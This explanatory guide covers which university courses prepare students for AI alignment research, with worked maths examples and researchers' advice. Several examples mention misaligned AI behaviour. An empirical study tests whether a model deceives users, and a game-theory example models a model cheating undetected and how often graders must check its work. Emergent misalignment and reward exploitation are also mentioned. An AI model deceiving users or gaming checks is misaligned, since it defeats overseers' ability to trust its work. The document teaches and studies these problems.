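# Which undergraduate courses best prepare students for AI alignment work

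## The courses most guides recommend, and what each is used for

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It belongs to the wider field of AI safety, which also covers problems such as deliberate misuse. No standard degree leads into alignment work, so students who want to do it often ask which university courses to take.

For technical work, the guides mostly recommend the same seven core courses: programming, linear algebra, calculus, probability, statistics, machine learning and deep learning. Machine learning covers methods that let a program learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI models. Students who plan to work in policy need a different mix of courses.

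The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours gives the fullest list of basics in its career review *AI safety technical research*. A reply to an undergraduate's forum post, *Asking for AI Safety Career Advice*, put the 80,000 Hours guide first in the "standard advice". The volunteer-run site AISafety.info gives a shorter answer in *What subjects should I study in university to prepare for alignment research?*. Nanda and Smith's *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* goes into more detail on particular skills, as does ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that trains engineers for safety research.

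All of this advice rests on the experience of people in the field, and none of the guides compares students who took the courses with students who did not. The agreement between the guides is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people influenced several of them. Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, reviewed the 80,000 Hours article and wrote a deep learning syllabus that Nanda and Smith recommend. According to 80,000 Hours, ARENA also uses that syllabus.

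### Three kinds of work

Empirical research means running experiments on existing AI models, mostly by writing code. A researcher might write a test for whether a model deceives its users, run it on several models, and look for a change in training that lowers the rate of deception.

Theoretical research means proving theorems or building formal models, often about systems that do not exist yet. 80,000 Hours describes the usual aim as working out what properties a safe learning algorithm should have, then looking for algorithms that have them or ways to check for them. There are fewer jobs of this kind.

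In both kinds, research leads propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, while contributors do the research. Empirical contributors need to be very good programmers. Leads program less, but they need more theoretical understanding and better judgement about which experiments are worth running. The vast majority of leads have a PhD.

AI governance is work on the laws, policies, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* lists previous research experience as the most important qualification for research jobs in this area. For more technical governance jobs, 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* lists a quantitative background as the main prerequisite. The core courses matter most for these technical jobs and for the two kinds of research.

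### Programming

80,000 Hours calls mathematics "much less important than programming and basic, practical ML" (machine learning). AISafety.info lists machine learning and mathematics as technical content but not programming, presumably because its writers took programming for granted.

A first programming course, ideally in Python, teaches students to write, test and debug small programs. Alignment researchers use these skills to write scripts that send a model thousands of prompts, save the answers and score them. ARENA participants spend part of their third week building a multiple-choice benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) and running current models on it.

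How much programming a student needs depends on the goal. Interpretability is research into how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. Nanda and Smith say that a student needs only basic Python to start on it, plus about a third of a set of 100 exercises in NumPy, a library for handling arrays of numbers.

Employers expect far more. 80,000 Hours quotes Google DeepMind's safety team as saying it would probably interview a research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic looked for people who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. No single course brings a student to that level, and the rest comes from projects, internships and jobs. Both tests predate today's coding agents, so their time estimates are now a poor guide.

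### Linear algebra

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer, largely by multiplying them by matrices. Linear algebra is the mathematics of these lists, called vectors, and of matrices.

Interpretability researchers use linear algebra to look for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to some trait. In a toy model with only three activations, a researcher might find that the average activation is (2, 1, 0) for happy prompts and (0, 1, 1) for sad ones. Subtracting the sad average from the happy one gives (2, 0, −1), a direction that points from sad to happy.

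Now a new prompt produces the activation (1, 3, 1). Its dot product with the direction, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up, is:

2×1 + 0×3 + (−1)×1 = 1

We can compare that score with the midpoint between the happy average, which scores 4, and the sad average, which scores −1. The midpoint is 1.5, so the new prompt falls slightly on the sad side even though its score is positive. The 3 in the middle has no effect because the happy and sad averages are equal there.

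Real studies follow the same steps with thousands of activations. *Persona Matters* (2026) asked a model 20 questions per trait, once with instructions that encouraged the trait and once with instructions that encouraged its opposite, then averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used the dot product to measure how strongly a trait was present, then added multiples of the trait's direction to the model's activations while it played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

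That last step is there because the two sets of prompts might differ in some way other than the trait. If moving the activations along the direction changes the model's behavior, the direction has at least some causal role. In the toy case, adding the direction once turns (1, 3, 1) into (3, 3, 0) and raises the score from 1 to 6.

Nanda and Smith ask for a deep, intuitive grasp of what a basis is, what happens when it changes, and why a matrix is a map from one vector space to another. They treat eigenvalues and singular value decomposition as a bonus, and these usually come late in a first course. One good linear algebra course is therefore enough to begin, as long as the student learns the geometry as well as the calculations.

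### Calculus

Training a network means adjusting its weights (the numbers it learns) to reduce its loss (a measure of its error). Calculus shows whether to raise or lower each weight.

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight w. The input is 2 and the correct answer is 6, so the loss is (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the loss is 16. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss is 2(2w − 6) × 2, which is −16 at w = 1. The slope is negative, so increasing w will lower the loss.

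Gradient descent, the standard training method, subtracts the slope times a step size. With a step size of 0.1:

w = 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6

The loss drops from 16 to 0.64. A second step gives w = 2.92, close to the ideal value of 3. The step size matters, because at 0.3 the first step would have overshot to w = 5.8 and raised the loss to about 31.

Software finds the slopes for a large model's billions of weights by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers, a procedure called backpropagation. Alignment researchers depend on it whenever they train a model further, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a model towards answers that people prefer.

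Software does the differentiation, so students need to understand the process more than they need to solve difficult integrals quickly. The only calculus topics Nanda and Smith list are gradients, the chain rule and the idea behind backpropagation. Students normally learn gradients of functions with many variables in a second calculus course, so most should plan to take both.

### Probability and statistics

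A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and usually picks among them at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A probability course teaches the ideas needed to reason about this, including random variables, expected values and distributions. Nanda and Smith add the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent measurements approximately follows a bell curve. The usual error bars on a test score are based on this theorem.

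Statistics puts those ideas to work on data. Suppose two models each take 200 safety tests. Model A fails 12 of them (6%) and model B fails 20 (10%). Model A looks safer by 4 percentage points, but some gap would appear by chance even between equally safe models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for checking. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one set of tests to another, is:

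√(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 points

The approximate 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −1.3 to 9.3 points. The interval includes zero, so the tests do not establish that A is safer. With the same failure rates, each model would need about 350 tests for the interval to exclude zero.

A better analysis might show whether the models differ without any new tests. The calculation above treats the two sets of results as independent. If both models took the same 200 tests, Miller recommends analyzing the difference between their results on each test. If both models failed 10 tests, A alone failed 2, and B alone failed 10, the interval shrinks to between 0.6 and 7.4 points, which excludes zero. A student who knows only the first formula would miss this difference.

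In simulations with 100 test questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The approximation fails completely when a model passes every test, because the formula then gives an error of zero, which implies that the model is certain to be perfectly safe. They recommend other intervals for small tests, such as the Wilson interval, which standard software already includes.

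80,000 Hours says only that statistics "can be useful too", but it matters more than that for anyone who plans to test models. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. Miller's paper on this problem is on the reading list for Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), a seminar on AI safety and alignment. An empirical researcher would benefit from a course that covers confidence intervals, paired comparisons and experimental design.

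### Machine learning and deep learning

An introductory machine learning course teaches students to fit a model to data, measure its loss and check how well it does on examples it was not trained on. A deep learning course then covers neural networks and how to train them. AISafety.info recommends a firm grasp of deep learning, especially transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It also recommends reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

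Nearly all empirical alignment work draws on these courses. To find out whether a model has learned to exploit a flaw in its reward, a researcher has to understand how the reward changed the model. Interpretability requires more detailed knowledge. Nanda and Smith suggest building a working copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and think anyone who can do so basically understands the transformer.

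These courses come late in a degree because they depend on the others. Students in the University of Toronto's deep learning course, *CSC413H1F Fall2025* (2025), should already have taken machine learning, linear algebra and multivariate calculus, and must read and write Python well. A student who leaves linear algebra until the third year may not reach deep learning before graduating. 80,000 Hours advises students in other subjects to check whether they can take a machine learning course, and lists free online courses for those who cannot.

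### University courses in alignment itself

Universities now offer courses on alignment itself, so 80,000 Hours' statement that "there probably aren't (yet) university courses you can take" is out of date. Early in 2024, the instructor of a Toronto alignment course wrote in *About This Course* (2024) that it was probably only the fifth regular course on the subject at a major university. Many more have started since, including Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), UMass's *CS 690S* (2026), Amherst College's *Neural Safety Net* (2025) and the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), which also counts as a University of Toronto course.

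| Course | Who it is for | Background the instructors state |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, fall 2025 | Graduate level | Required: proofs, probability, information theory, undergraduate machine learning, Python |
| Oxford, five days in October 2025 | Lectures open to all Oxford students, labs for one doctoral programme | Probability, optimisation, machine learning, deep learning basics, Python |
| UMass, spring 2026 | Graduate level | Strongly recommended: programming, linear algebra, probability and statistics, multivariate calculus, graduate machine learning, some reinforcement learning |
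| Amherst College, fall 2025 | Undergraduates | One introductory computer science course |
| Fields Institute, fall 2026 | Graduate level | No formal prerequisites |

The Harvard, Oxford and UMass instructors all want students to know programming, probability and machine learning, which matches the guides' list. Only Harvard requires proofs, which is relevant to the dispute over how much theory to take. The lack of prerequisites at the Fields Institute probably means little, since a graduate mathematics course attracts people who already know a lot of mathematics. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* recommends a graduate machine learning course and one course that studies agents, which could be in economics or decision analysis.

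Prerequisites show what an instructor thinks students need to keep up with a course, which is weaker evidence than data on what made people good at research. Harvard's staff also tested applicants directly, by having them reproduce a published result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. The head teaching assistant describes the process in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* and reports that 274 people filled out an interest form. Reproducing the result requires far more programming and practical machine learning than proof-writing.

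The same teaching assistant doubts the course would have gone as well with undergraduates, because the staff played down grades and gave loose guidance, an approach that relied on students' motivation to learn. The course at Amherst College suggests that an undergraduate version is possible with a different design. Its students learn to state safety properties in precise mathematical language and to check whether a system meets them.

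AI tools have changed these courses too. Harvard encouraged students to use them and so set more ambitious projects. At UMass, students may use AI for everything except frequent short quizzes in class, which test whether they understood the readings and homework.

Most undergraduates still can't take an alignment course. UMass, for example, limits its course to graduate students in computer science (Five Colleges, *Computer Science 690S*). Student groups can fill some of the gap. MIT's group, MAIA, runs *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group that starts with the basics of machine learning and requires no work outside its weekly meetings.

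## How much mathematics and theory to take beyond the core

Undergraduates have to decide how many courses to take beyond the core in mathematics and theoretical computer science (the mathematical study of algorithms, computability and how hard problems are to solve). Some alignment researchers tell them to take few extra courses and start research early. Others tell them to study widely first, or to pick the hardest theory courses they can manage.

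How much mathematics and theory students need beyond the core depends mostly on the kind of research they want to do. Those planning to do empirical research need little more, while those planning to do theory need at least proofs, algorithms and some complexity theory. The evidence for this is mostly researchers' accounts of what worked for them.

### The case for starting research early

Ngo (2023) says in *AGI safety career advice* that deep learning is a much shallower field than mathematics or physics, so people from those fields don't need to study its theory for a long time before doing research in it, though they often think they do. First-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin, and students can learn the rest as they go. Ngo considers coding skill a much more important prerequisite.

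In *ML safety research advice*, a 2024 forum post on empirical work, gabem suggests taking one or two machine learning classes, then doing many small projects with a mentor or talented collaborators. gabem repeats a remark that deep learning takes only one chapter of calculus and five pages of linear algebra. But gabem's own list includes probability, partial derivatives, the chain rule, matrix inverses and eigenvectors, which is most of the mathematics in the core courses.

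The main argument for stopping there is that courses teach only part of what researchers do. Problem sets have known answers, and the lectures usually supply the method. A researcher has to choose the question, design an experiment that could answer it, and notice when an exciting result comes from a bug. People learn these skills by trying them and getting feedback. Ngo thinks alignment is short of mentors above all, so students with little research experience should make finding a good one their main priority. Students also need free time to be useful to a mentor, and extra courses reduce it.

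Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, also wants students to get research experience early, but asks for firmer foundations. He says students can start deep learning after about one semester of mathematics if they keep studying mathematics alongside it, and that those who stop will eventually run into trouble. Rogers-Smith copied material from several other researchers and received comments from Ngo, so these guides aren't independent of each other either.

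### The case for studying widely first

Leike (2016), in *AI safety syllabus*, told undergraduates to choose harder classes over easier ones, and to favour mathematics and theoretical computer science over applied computer science. Leike didn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that hard theory courses train careful reasoning, which was likely to be useful whatever advanced AI turned out to look like. The syllabus predates the transformer, and 80,000 Hours, which hosts it, added a note in April 2024 pointing readers to newer material.

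Even in 2016, Leike considered other subjects more relevant than theoretical computer science. His reading list starts with machine learning, statistics, reinforcement learning and deep learning. Complexity theory and formal logic come later, under "more remotely related".

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argues in *Study Guide* (2021) that alignment would be better understood if the field's existing tools were enough. Researchers therefore need tools from other fields, but can't be sure in advance which ones. The first course in a subject introduces its questions and tools, and later courses add less. So he recommends that students take many introductory courses, keep a list of 10 to 20 hard problems in mind, and try each new tool on one of them.

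Wentworth's list runs from differential equations to synthetic biology. One commenter objected that nobody could cover it in a reasonable time and that students would do better to find a mentor. Wentworth does say that students don't need all of it, and that the advice is wrong for anyone who already struggles with a normal course load. Another commenter, who had studied much of the list, reported four years later that it was very useful for modelling the world but couldn't yet say whether it would help to improve the world.

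In the guide, Wentworth warns against subjects that seem very general but rarely prove useful, and advises skipping the core courses in analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus. A commenter replied that analysis, abstract algebra and topology are the basis of most higher mathematics. Wentworth answered that intermediate courses review the useful parts, and described learning measure theory (the rigorous basis of probability) through mathematical finance.

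That may work for a strong student, but some alignment theory needs analysis. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, one of the theoretical projects that most excite Ngo, represents uncertainty with sets of probability distributions and draws heavily on analysis. A student who wants to work on it should take those courses.

### What algorithms, complexity and computability add

An algorithms course teaches students to estimate how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. Suppose an interpretability researcher wants to find the smallest group of a model's components that can produce some behavior without the others. With 30 components there are 2³⁰ possible groups, or about 1.07 billion. Checking all of them at 1,000 tests a second would take about 12 days, and with 40 components it would take about 35 years.

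A faster method starts with all 30 components and repeatedly removes the one that matters least. This needs at most 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 tests. But it can miss the smallest group, because a component that looks useless at the start might have been able to replace several others.

Complexity theory helps a researcher judge whether a fast method that always works is likely to exist. Its standard hard problem is satisfiability, or deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list. Nobody has found a fast method that always solves it. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check, and that a fast way to solve the problem would give a fast way to solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check.

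Students learn to show that a new problem is at least as hard by translating satisfiability into it. Take the condition "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false", and write true as 1 and false as 0. Only one of the eight possible settings breaks it: x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1. A single unit in a neural network can detect that setting by computing:

max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

The result is 1 for the setting that breaks the condition and 0 for the other seven. A network that adds up the outputs of one such unit for each condition outputs 0 exactly when the variables meet every condition. So a fast way to tell whether any such input makes a network output 0 would also solve satisfiability.

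Many safety questions have this form, because they ask whether any input can make a network produce a forbidden output. A researcher who knows the result won't spend a year looking for a fast method that gives the right answer for every network. Fast methods could still exist for particular networks, or for networks that developers train to be easy to check.

Computability theory covers problems that no program can solve, however long it runs. For example, no checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether that program will ever send a forbidden message. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, making the prediction wrong.

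Computability theory shows that no checker can correctly decide whether a program is safe for every possible program. Researchers can still prove that one particular system is safe, so computability affects daily work less than algorithms or complexity does. A few weeks on it within a broader theory course is enough for most students.

### Proofs and the other subjects on Wentworth's list

In a proof-based course, students mainly write proofs rather than do routine calculations. Theorists need to be able to write proofs. Universities often teach this skill in a first analysis course, which Wentworth considers mostly useless apart from the practice in proofs. Proof-based linear algebra is a better choice for most students because it teaches the same skill while deepening a core subject. Rogers-Smith also suggests a more theoretical linear algebra class after the introductory one.

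Bayesian probability is a way of updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose 1% of models have a hidden fault, and a test catches 90% of the faulty ones but also flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 models, the test flags 90 faulty models and 495 sound ones, so a flagged model has a 90/585 (about 15%) chance of being faulty. Many ordinary probability courses cover this calculation. Wentworth would prefer a fully Bayesian course but took the ordinary kind and then read a Bayesian textbook.

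Convex optimisation is the study of how to minimise bowl-shaped functions, often under constraints. Wentworth expects it to become a standard course, as linear algebra did in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s. The loss of a deep network isn't bowl-shaped, so the course's guarantees don't carry over, but its methods for handling constraints are still useful.

Suppose a model's usefulness is 6x − x², where x is the number of hours it works unsupervised. Usefulness peaks at x = 3, but a safety rule caps x at 2. The slope at the cap is 6 − 2×2 = 2, so raising the cap slightly would add about 2 points of usefulness per extra hour. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier for the safety rule.

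Economics and game theory supply models of agents with different goals. Wentworth thinks a successful theory of agency will probably involve market-like structures, and recommends studying games in which some players know more than others. Training an AI model can be like this. Suppose a model gains 1 point when it cheats on a task undetected and loses 9 when graders catch it. If graders check a fraction p of its work and always spot cheating, the average gain from cheating is:

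(1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p

Cheating stops being worthwhile once graders check more than 10% of the work. If they miss half the cheating in the work they check, they need to check more than 20%.

An introductory course is enough for examples like these. They are useful to empirical researchers too, but a student could learn any one of them in an afternoon, which is one argument against spending a term on each subject.

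### Empirical or theoretical research as the goal

Both sides agree that theorists need more mathematics. Ngo says success in alignment theory seems to require exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and good philosophical intuitions. As a rough test, Rogers-Smith suggests asking whether the student could get into a top PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science after spending a whole degree preparing for it. 80,000 Hours also links theoretical work with a very strong background in one of those subjects.

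Wentworth and Ngo disagree more about which research is worth doing. Wentworth studies natural abstractions, the idea that many different minds would come to describe the world with the same concepts. Ngo lists this work among the directions that newcomers overrate. Wentworth recommends his course list mainly to people who want to do similar research, so a student who agrees with Ngo has less reason to follow it.

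Theorists still need deep learning. Ngo tells them to learn to code and to work with models regularly. Wentworth recommends a machine learning course where students build as much as possible from scratch, because a course that only shows how to use ready-made software is "basically useless" for theory.

Theory is also a riskier career. Rogers-Smith warned in 2022 that it builds fewer transferable skills and brings less credibility outside the alignment community, and knew of only one organisation, the Alignment Research Center, with jobs for theoretical contributors, but admitted to knowing little about theoretical work. In 2024 gabem wrote that theory was less popular than empirical research. The Fields Institute's 2026 course suggests growing interest among mathematicians, but it doesn't show that there are more jobs. Since both earlier descriptions are now old, students should look at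 current openings before they commit to theory.

### Learning theory when a project needs it

Empirical researchers can learn a lot of mathematics as they need it. Working on a project, they discover which ideas they are missing and have a reason to learn them. AI models make this easier, and gabem suggests sending one a screenshot of any notation a student doesn't understand.

Looking up mathematics as needed works badly when students don't know what they're missing. Wentworth's best argument for breadth is that people can look up a tool only if they know it exists. A student who has never heard of paired comparisons, for example, won't search for the formula.

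Some skills also take too long to pick up in the middle of a project. Wentworth needed three textbooks and two courses to learn linear algebra well, followed by two more courses on linear systems. Writing proofs takes similar practice. So it makes sense to take courses in skills that build slowly and to learn individual theorems and techniques as they come up.

### PhD admissions and the cost in time

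Publications and reference letters mostly decide who gets into a machine learning PhD, according to Rogers-Smith. In 2022, an applicant needed roughly one first-author paper at a workshop (a smaller event attached to a conference) and one paper as about third author at a major conference to have a decent chance at a top-20 programme. Papers finished after the application don't count, so in a four-year degree the summers of the second and third years are especially valuable for research.

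Hard courses add little to such an application, and a bad grade in one can hurt it. They probably matter more for a PhD in mathematics or theoretical computer science, where they are closer to the research. Leike, who advised taking harder courses, also valued publications and told students to join a research group early in their degree.

A very demanding mathematics or algorithms course can take 25 hours a week. Over a 15-week term, that comes to:

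25 × 15 = 375 hours

Google DeepMind's old hiring test allowed about that long for reproducing a paper. With coding agents, a student could now do several small projects in the same time.

A hard course adds less work than its total hours suggest, because students need the credits anyway and would otherwise take another course. If the hard course takes 25 hours a week and an ordinary one takes 10, the difference over a 15-week term is 225 hours. That is about 2% of the 10,400 hours available over four years to a student who works 50 hours a week all year. Eight hard courses would take up about 17%. Timing matters as well, since 25 hours is half of a 50-hour week and leaves little room for research that term.

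Students who aren't sure about theory can try it in about a quarter of the time the hard course would take. Rogers-Smith suggests reading about one topic in mathematical alignment for around 50 hours, then spending another 50 trying to say something new about it. This is also much closer to what theorists do than the course is.

### Choosing between electives

A student on the Effective Altruism Forum asked in *Best ML courses for AI safety?* whether to take deep learning, computer vision or advanced algorithm analysis. Deep learning should come first for both empirical and theoretical researchers, because both need to understand current models.

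The second choice depends on the goal. Advanced algorithms suits a future theorist who has already taken an introductory algorithms course. Students who haven't should take the introductory course first, since it usually covers dynamic programming and NP-completeness, two of the topics Wentworth most wants them to learn.

For a student who plans to do empirical research, the format of a course can matter more than its subject. A computer vision course with a substantial project might be worth more than a natural language processing course with only exams, because the project gives practice in research and could lead to a reference letter. Rogers-Smith recommends graduate project courses for research experience and notes that professors will probably grade them leniently. If none of the remaining electives has a project, the student should take the one with the lightest workload and spend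 the extra time on research.

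## Mathematics or computer science as the degree

A degree in either mathematics or computer science can include all seven core courses, so the choice of major mostly determines which of them a student has to add to the degree's required courses. A school-leaver near Zurich asked about this choice on an online forum. The student loved mathematics and physics, programmed a little for fun, and believed research on AI risk required a computer science degree.

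A respondent with two mathematics degrees, who had researched risks to humanity's survival, said that it didn't. Nearly all technical AI safety work needs mathematics, and students may learn it better in a mathematics or physics degree. They can pick up programming during the degree. Moving from abstract to applied work is also easier than the reverse, so mathematics may keep the most options open.

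A doctoral student in statistics who was researching AI safety agreed about which way students move between the two fields but still recommended computer science. Most AI safety work happens in computer science, so someone who starts there doesn't have to switch. If impact were the only concern, the student would choose computer science first and statistics second.

Both arguments can be right, because they suit students with different plans. A student who is sure they want to run experiments on AI models gains little from keeping mathematical physics open. The school-leaver had only just started looking into AI risk, so keeping other options open was worth more to them. The first respondent also advised against settling on AI risk too quickly.

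### What each major leaves out

Suppose a language model gives two possible next words the scores a and b. A function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities, and the first word gets:

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If the scores are 1,000 and 999, a program that follows this formula literally fails, because e¹⁰⁰⁰ is far larger than the biggest number that computers normally store. Programmers avoid the problem by subtracting the larger score from both, which gives:

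e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73

A mathematics student can prove in one line that the subtraction doesn't change the answer, but might not expect the original program to fail. A computer science student is more likely to expect the failure, but may have to accept the fix without being able to prove it. Either student could learn what they're missing here in an afternoon.

Larger gaps in a student's knowledge take longer to fill. The case for mathematics assumes that proofs are harder to learn alone than programming, which seems plausible because a broken program often shows an error straight away, while a wrong proof can look fine to the person who wrote it. But a student who can write short scripts is still far below the level that employers described to 80,000 Hours. Some safety projects also need websites that collect people's judgments of a model's answers, and few mathematics courses teach the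 ordinary software skills needed to build them.

Both degrees include courses that an alignment researcher may never use. The respondent who favoured mathematics gave databases and computability theory as examples from computer science, but admitted that mathematics and physics have many such courses too. The respondent also thought the case for mathematics was weaker where a student could take a machine learning degree.

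### The case for statistics

The doctoral student ranked statistics second because it includes statistical learning (also called machine learning) and causal inference, which is working out whether one thing causes another. Another forum contributor wanted more people to study statistics because it also helps them judge scientific papers in any field. At an event this contributor attended, mathematics graduates talked about their jobs in industry, and most said they didn't use much of their mathematics and wished they had studied more statistics. The contributor therefore suggested applied mathematics with an emphasis on statistics. The graduates' comments are weak evidence because they came from a few speakers at one event, who were talking about industry in general.

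Causal inference is most useful when researchers can't run a clean experiment. Suppose a company adds a safety instruction to some of the tasks it gives a model, mostly the hard ones, and later counts the failures:

| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 16 of 80 (20%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 17 of 100 (17%) |
| Without it | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

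The model fails more often with the instruction overall, but less often on hard and easy tasks taken separately. The overall comparison is misleading because the company used the instruction mainly on hard tasks, where failures are more common anyway. With an equal mix of hard and easy tasks, the failure rates would be 12.5% with the instruction and 20% without it.

Alignment researchers have to watch for this problem when they study records of how people use a model, because they can't assign the tasks at random. A student can finish a computer science degree without encountering it. But the doctoral student noted that computer science departments do as much research on machine learning and causal inference as statistics departments do. That makes the case for taking statistics courses stronger than the case for a whole statistics degree.

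### Why the courses can matter more than the major

Both people who advised the school-leaver said the courses within a degree can matter more than its title. The first said the thesis topic and what students do outside their degree can also matter more, and suggested taking an online machine learning course early to see whether the student enjoyed the subject and was good at it.

A four-year degree might contain 32 courses. Students in either major can usually fill the gaps in their major with six or seven courses, about a fifth of the degree. The major matters more at universities that choose most of a student's courses, because students can't easily add what it leaves out. A joint degree in mathematics and computer science is worth considering there.

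### What alignment researchers studied

Around 2022, an interviewer asked eleven people in AI safety how they had entered the field. All had studied at least one scientific or technical subject at university, most often computer science or mathematics. William Saunders, Dan Hendrycks and Ethan Perez studied computer science, Ondrej Bajgar studied mathematics, and Scott Emmons studied both. Stephen Casper switched from biology to statistics and machine learning. Three of the eleven had dropped out of a PhD, and almost all the others had finished one or were working on one.

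The interviewer warned that this wasn't a random sample and that it left out people who had tried to enter the field and failed. Suppose 1,000 computer science majors try to get in and 30 succeed, while 200 mathematics majors try and 10 succeed. Computer science majors then make up 75% of the successful group, even though only 3% of them got in, compared with 5% of the mathematics majors. Anyone who interviewed only the successful people would wrongly conclude that computer science gave better odds.

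Success rates wouldn't settle the question either, since mathematics might attract students who would have done well in any subject. Similarly, the claim that most safety work happens in computer science doesn't show how each degree affects a student's chance of getting a job in safety.

An Anthropic employee who replied to the interviews described a different situation at the company. When the employee looked into the backgrounds of its technical staff, none had a PhD in machine learning, though Anthropic had since hired two people who did. The employee thought that Anthropic was unusual, but that its staff reflected a wider shift towards empirical work.

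MATS is a selective fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In 2024 it surveyed participants from its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of the respondents, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. At the time, 78% were working or interning on alignment or researching it independently.

Participants didn't need a PhD to enter the MATS fellowship or to do research afterwards. But MATS didn't report what they had studied, so its survey can't be used to choose between mathematics and computer science. More than half of the former participants didn't reply, and those who had found work in the field may have been more likely to do so.

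The MATS fellowship's acceptance rate also fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. In its call for the winter 2027 programme, MATS still says that people "from a wide range of backgrounds and career stages" can contribute, but this doesn't show who gets in.

One person who helps run the fellowship wrote that more and more mentors care mainly about research ability, usually in machine learning, and cited rising scores on a coding test as a sign that participants were getting better. Both points slightly favour computer science majors.

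The same person thought the balance might change as AI takes over more of the experimental work. Mentors might care more about knowing which problems matter, and theorists might be more in demand once AI agents make their ideas easier to test. One mentor had already chosen participants who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking, because most of the projects at a recent poster session seemed shallow.

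### Whether AI makes programming skill less valuable

AI agents now write much of the code in AI research, so students have less reason to choose a degree for its programming practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished the tasks the company's researchers gave them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

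Coding agents' success also depended heavily on the kind of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

At these rates, researchers still need to be able to tell good code from bad. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and a researcher needs half an hour to check an agent's attempt. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher redoes every failure by hand, the average time per task is:

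0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours

The average time falls to 1.13 hours at a success rate of 79% and rises to 2.75 hours at 25%. But if checking takes two hours, the average at 46% is 3.62 hours, so delegating takes longer than doing the task by hand. At that success rate, a researcher who skipped the check would accept a failed attempt more than half the time.

This favours computer science, because its students spend years reading code, finding bugs and learning how large systems fit together. The opposing argument is that agents will soon do the checking too, leaving people to decide which experiments are worth running. A computer science degree gives no special advantage in making those decisions.

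METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested both kinds of skill. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on tasks relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the models' abilities are still improving exponentially on tasks where software can check the answer, as it often can in coding.

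Models are still weaker at work that calls for judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Yet Newsroom America also reports that the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Some of the designs may have been competent but not worth using.

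The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers had similar complaints about their agents' judgment, although one had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2027 will graduate in 2031, and if agents' judgment keeps improving at the pace METR saw, people may have lost much of their advantage over agents by then.

### Whether AI makes mathematical skill less valuable

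Mathematics has changed at least as quickly. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), who both work in MIT's mathematics department, say in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics in September and early October. 69.9% of those who answered the question said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all replied before OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems on October 6, so the figure might be higher now.

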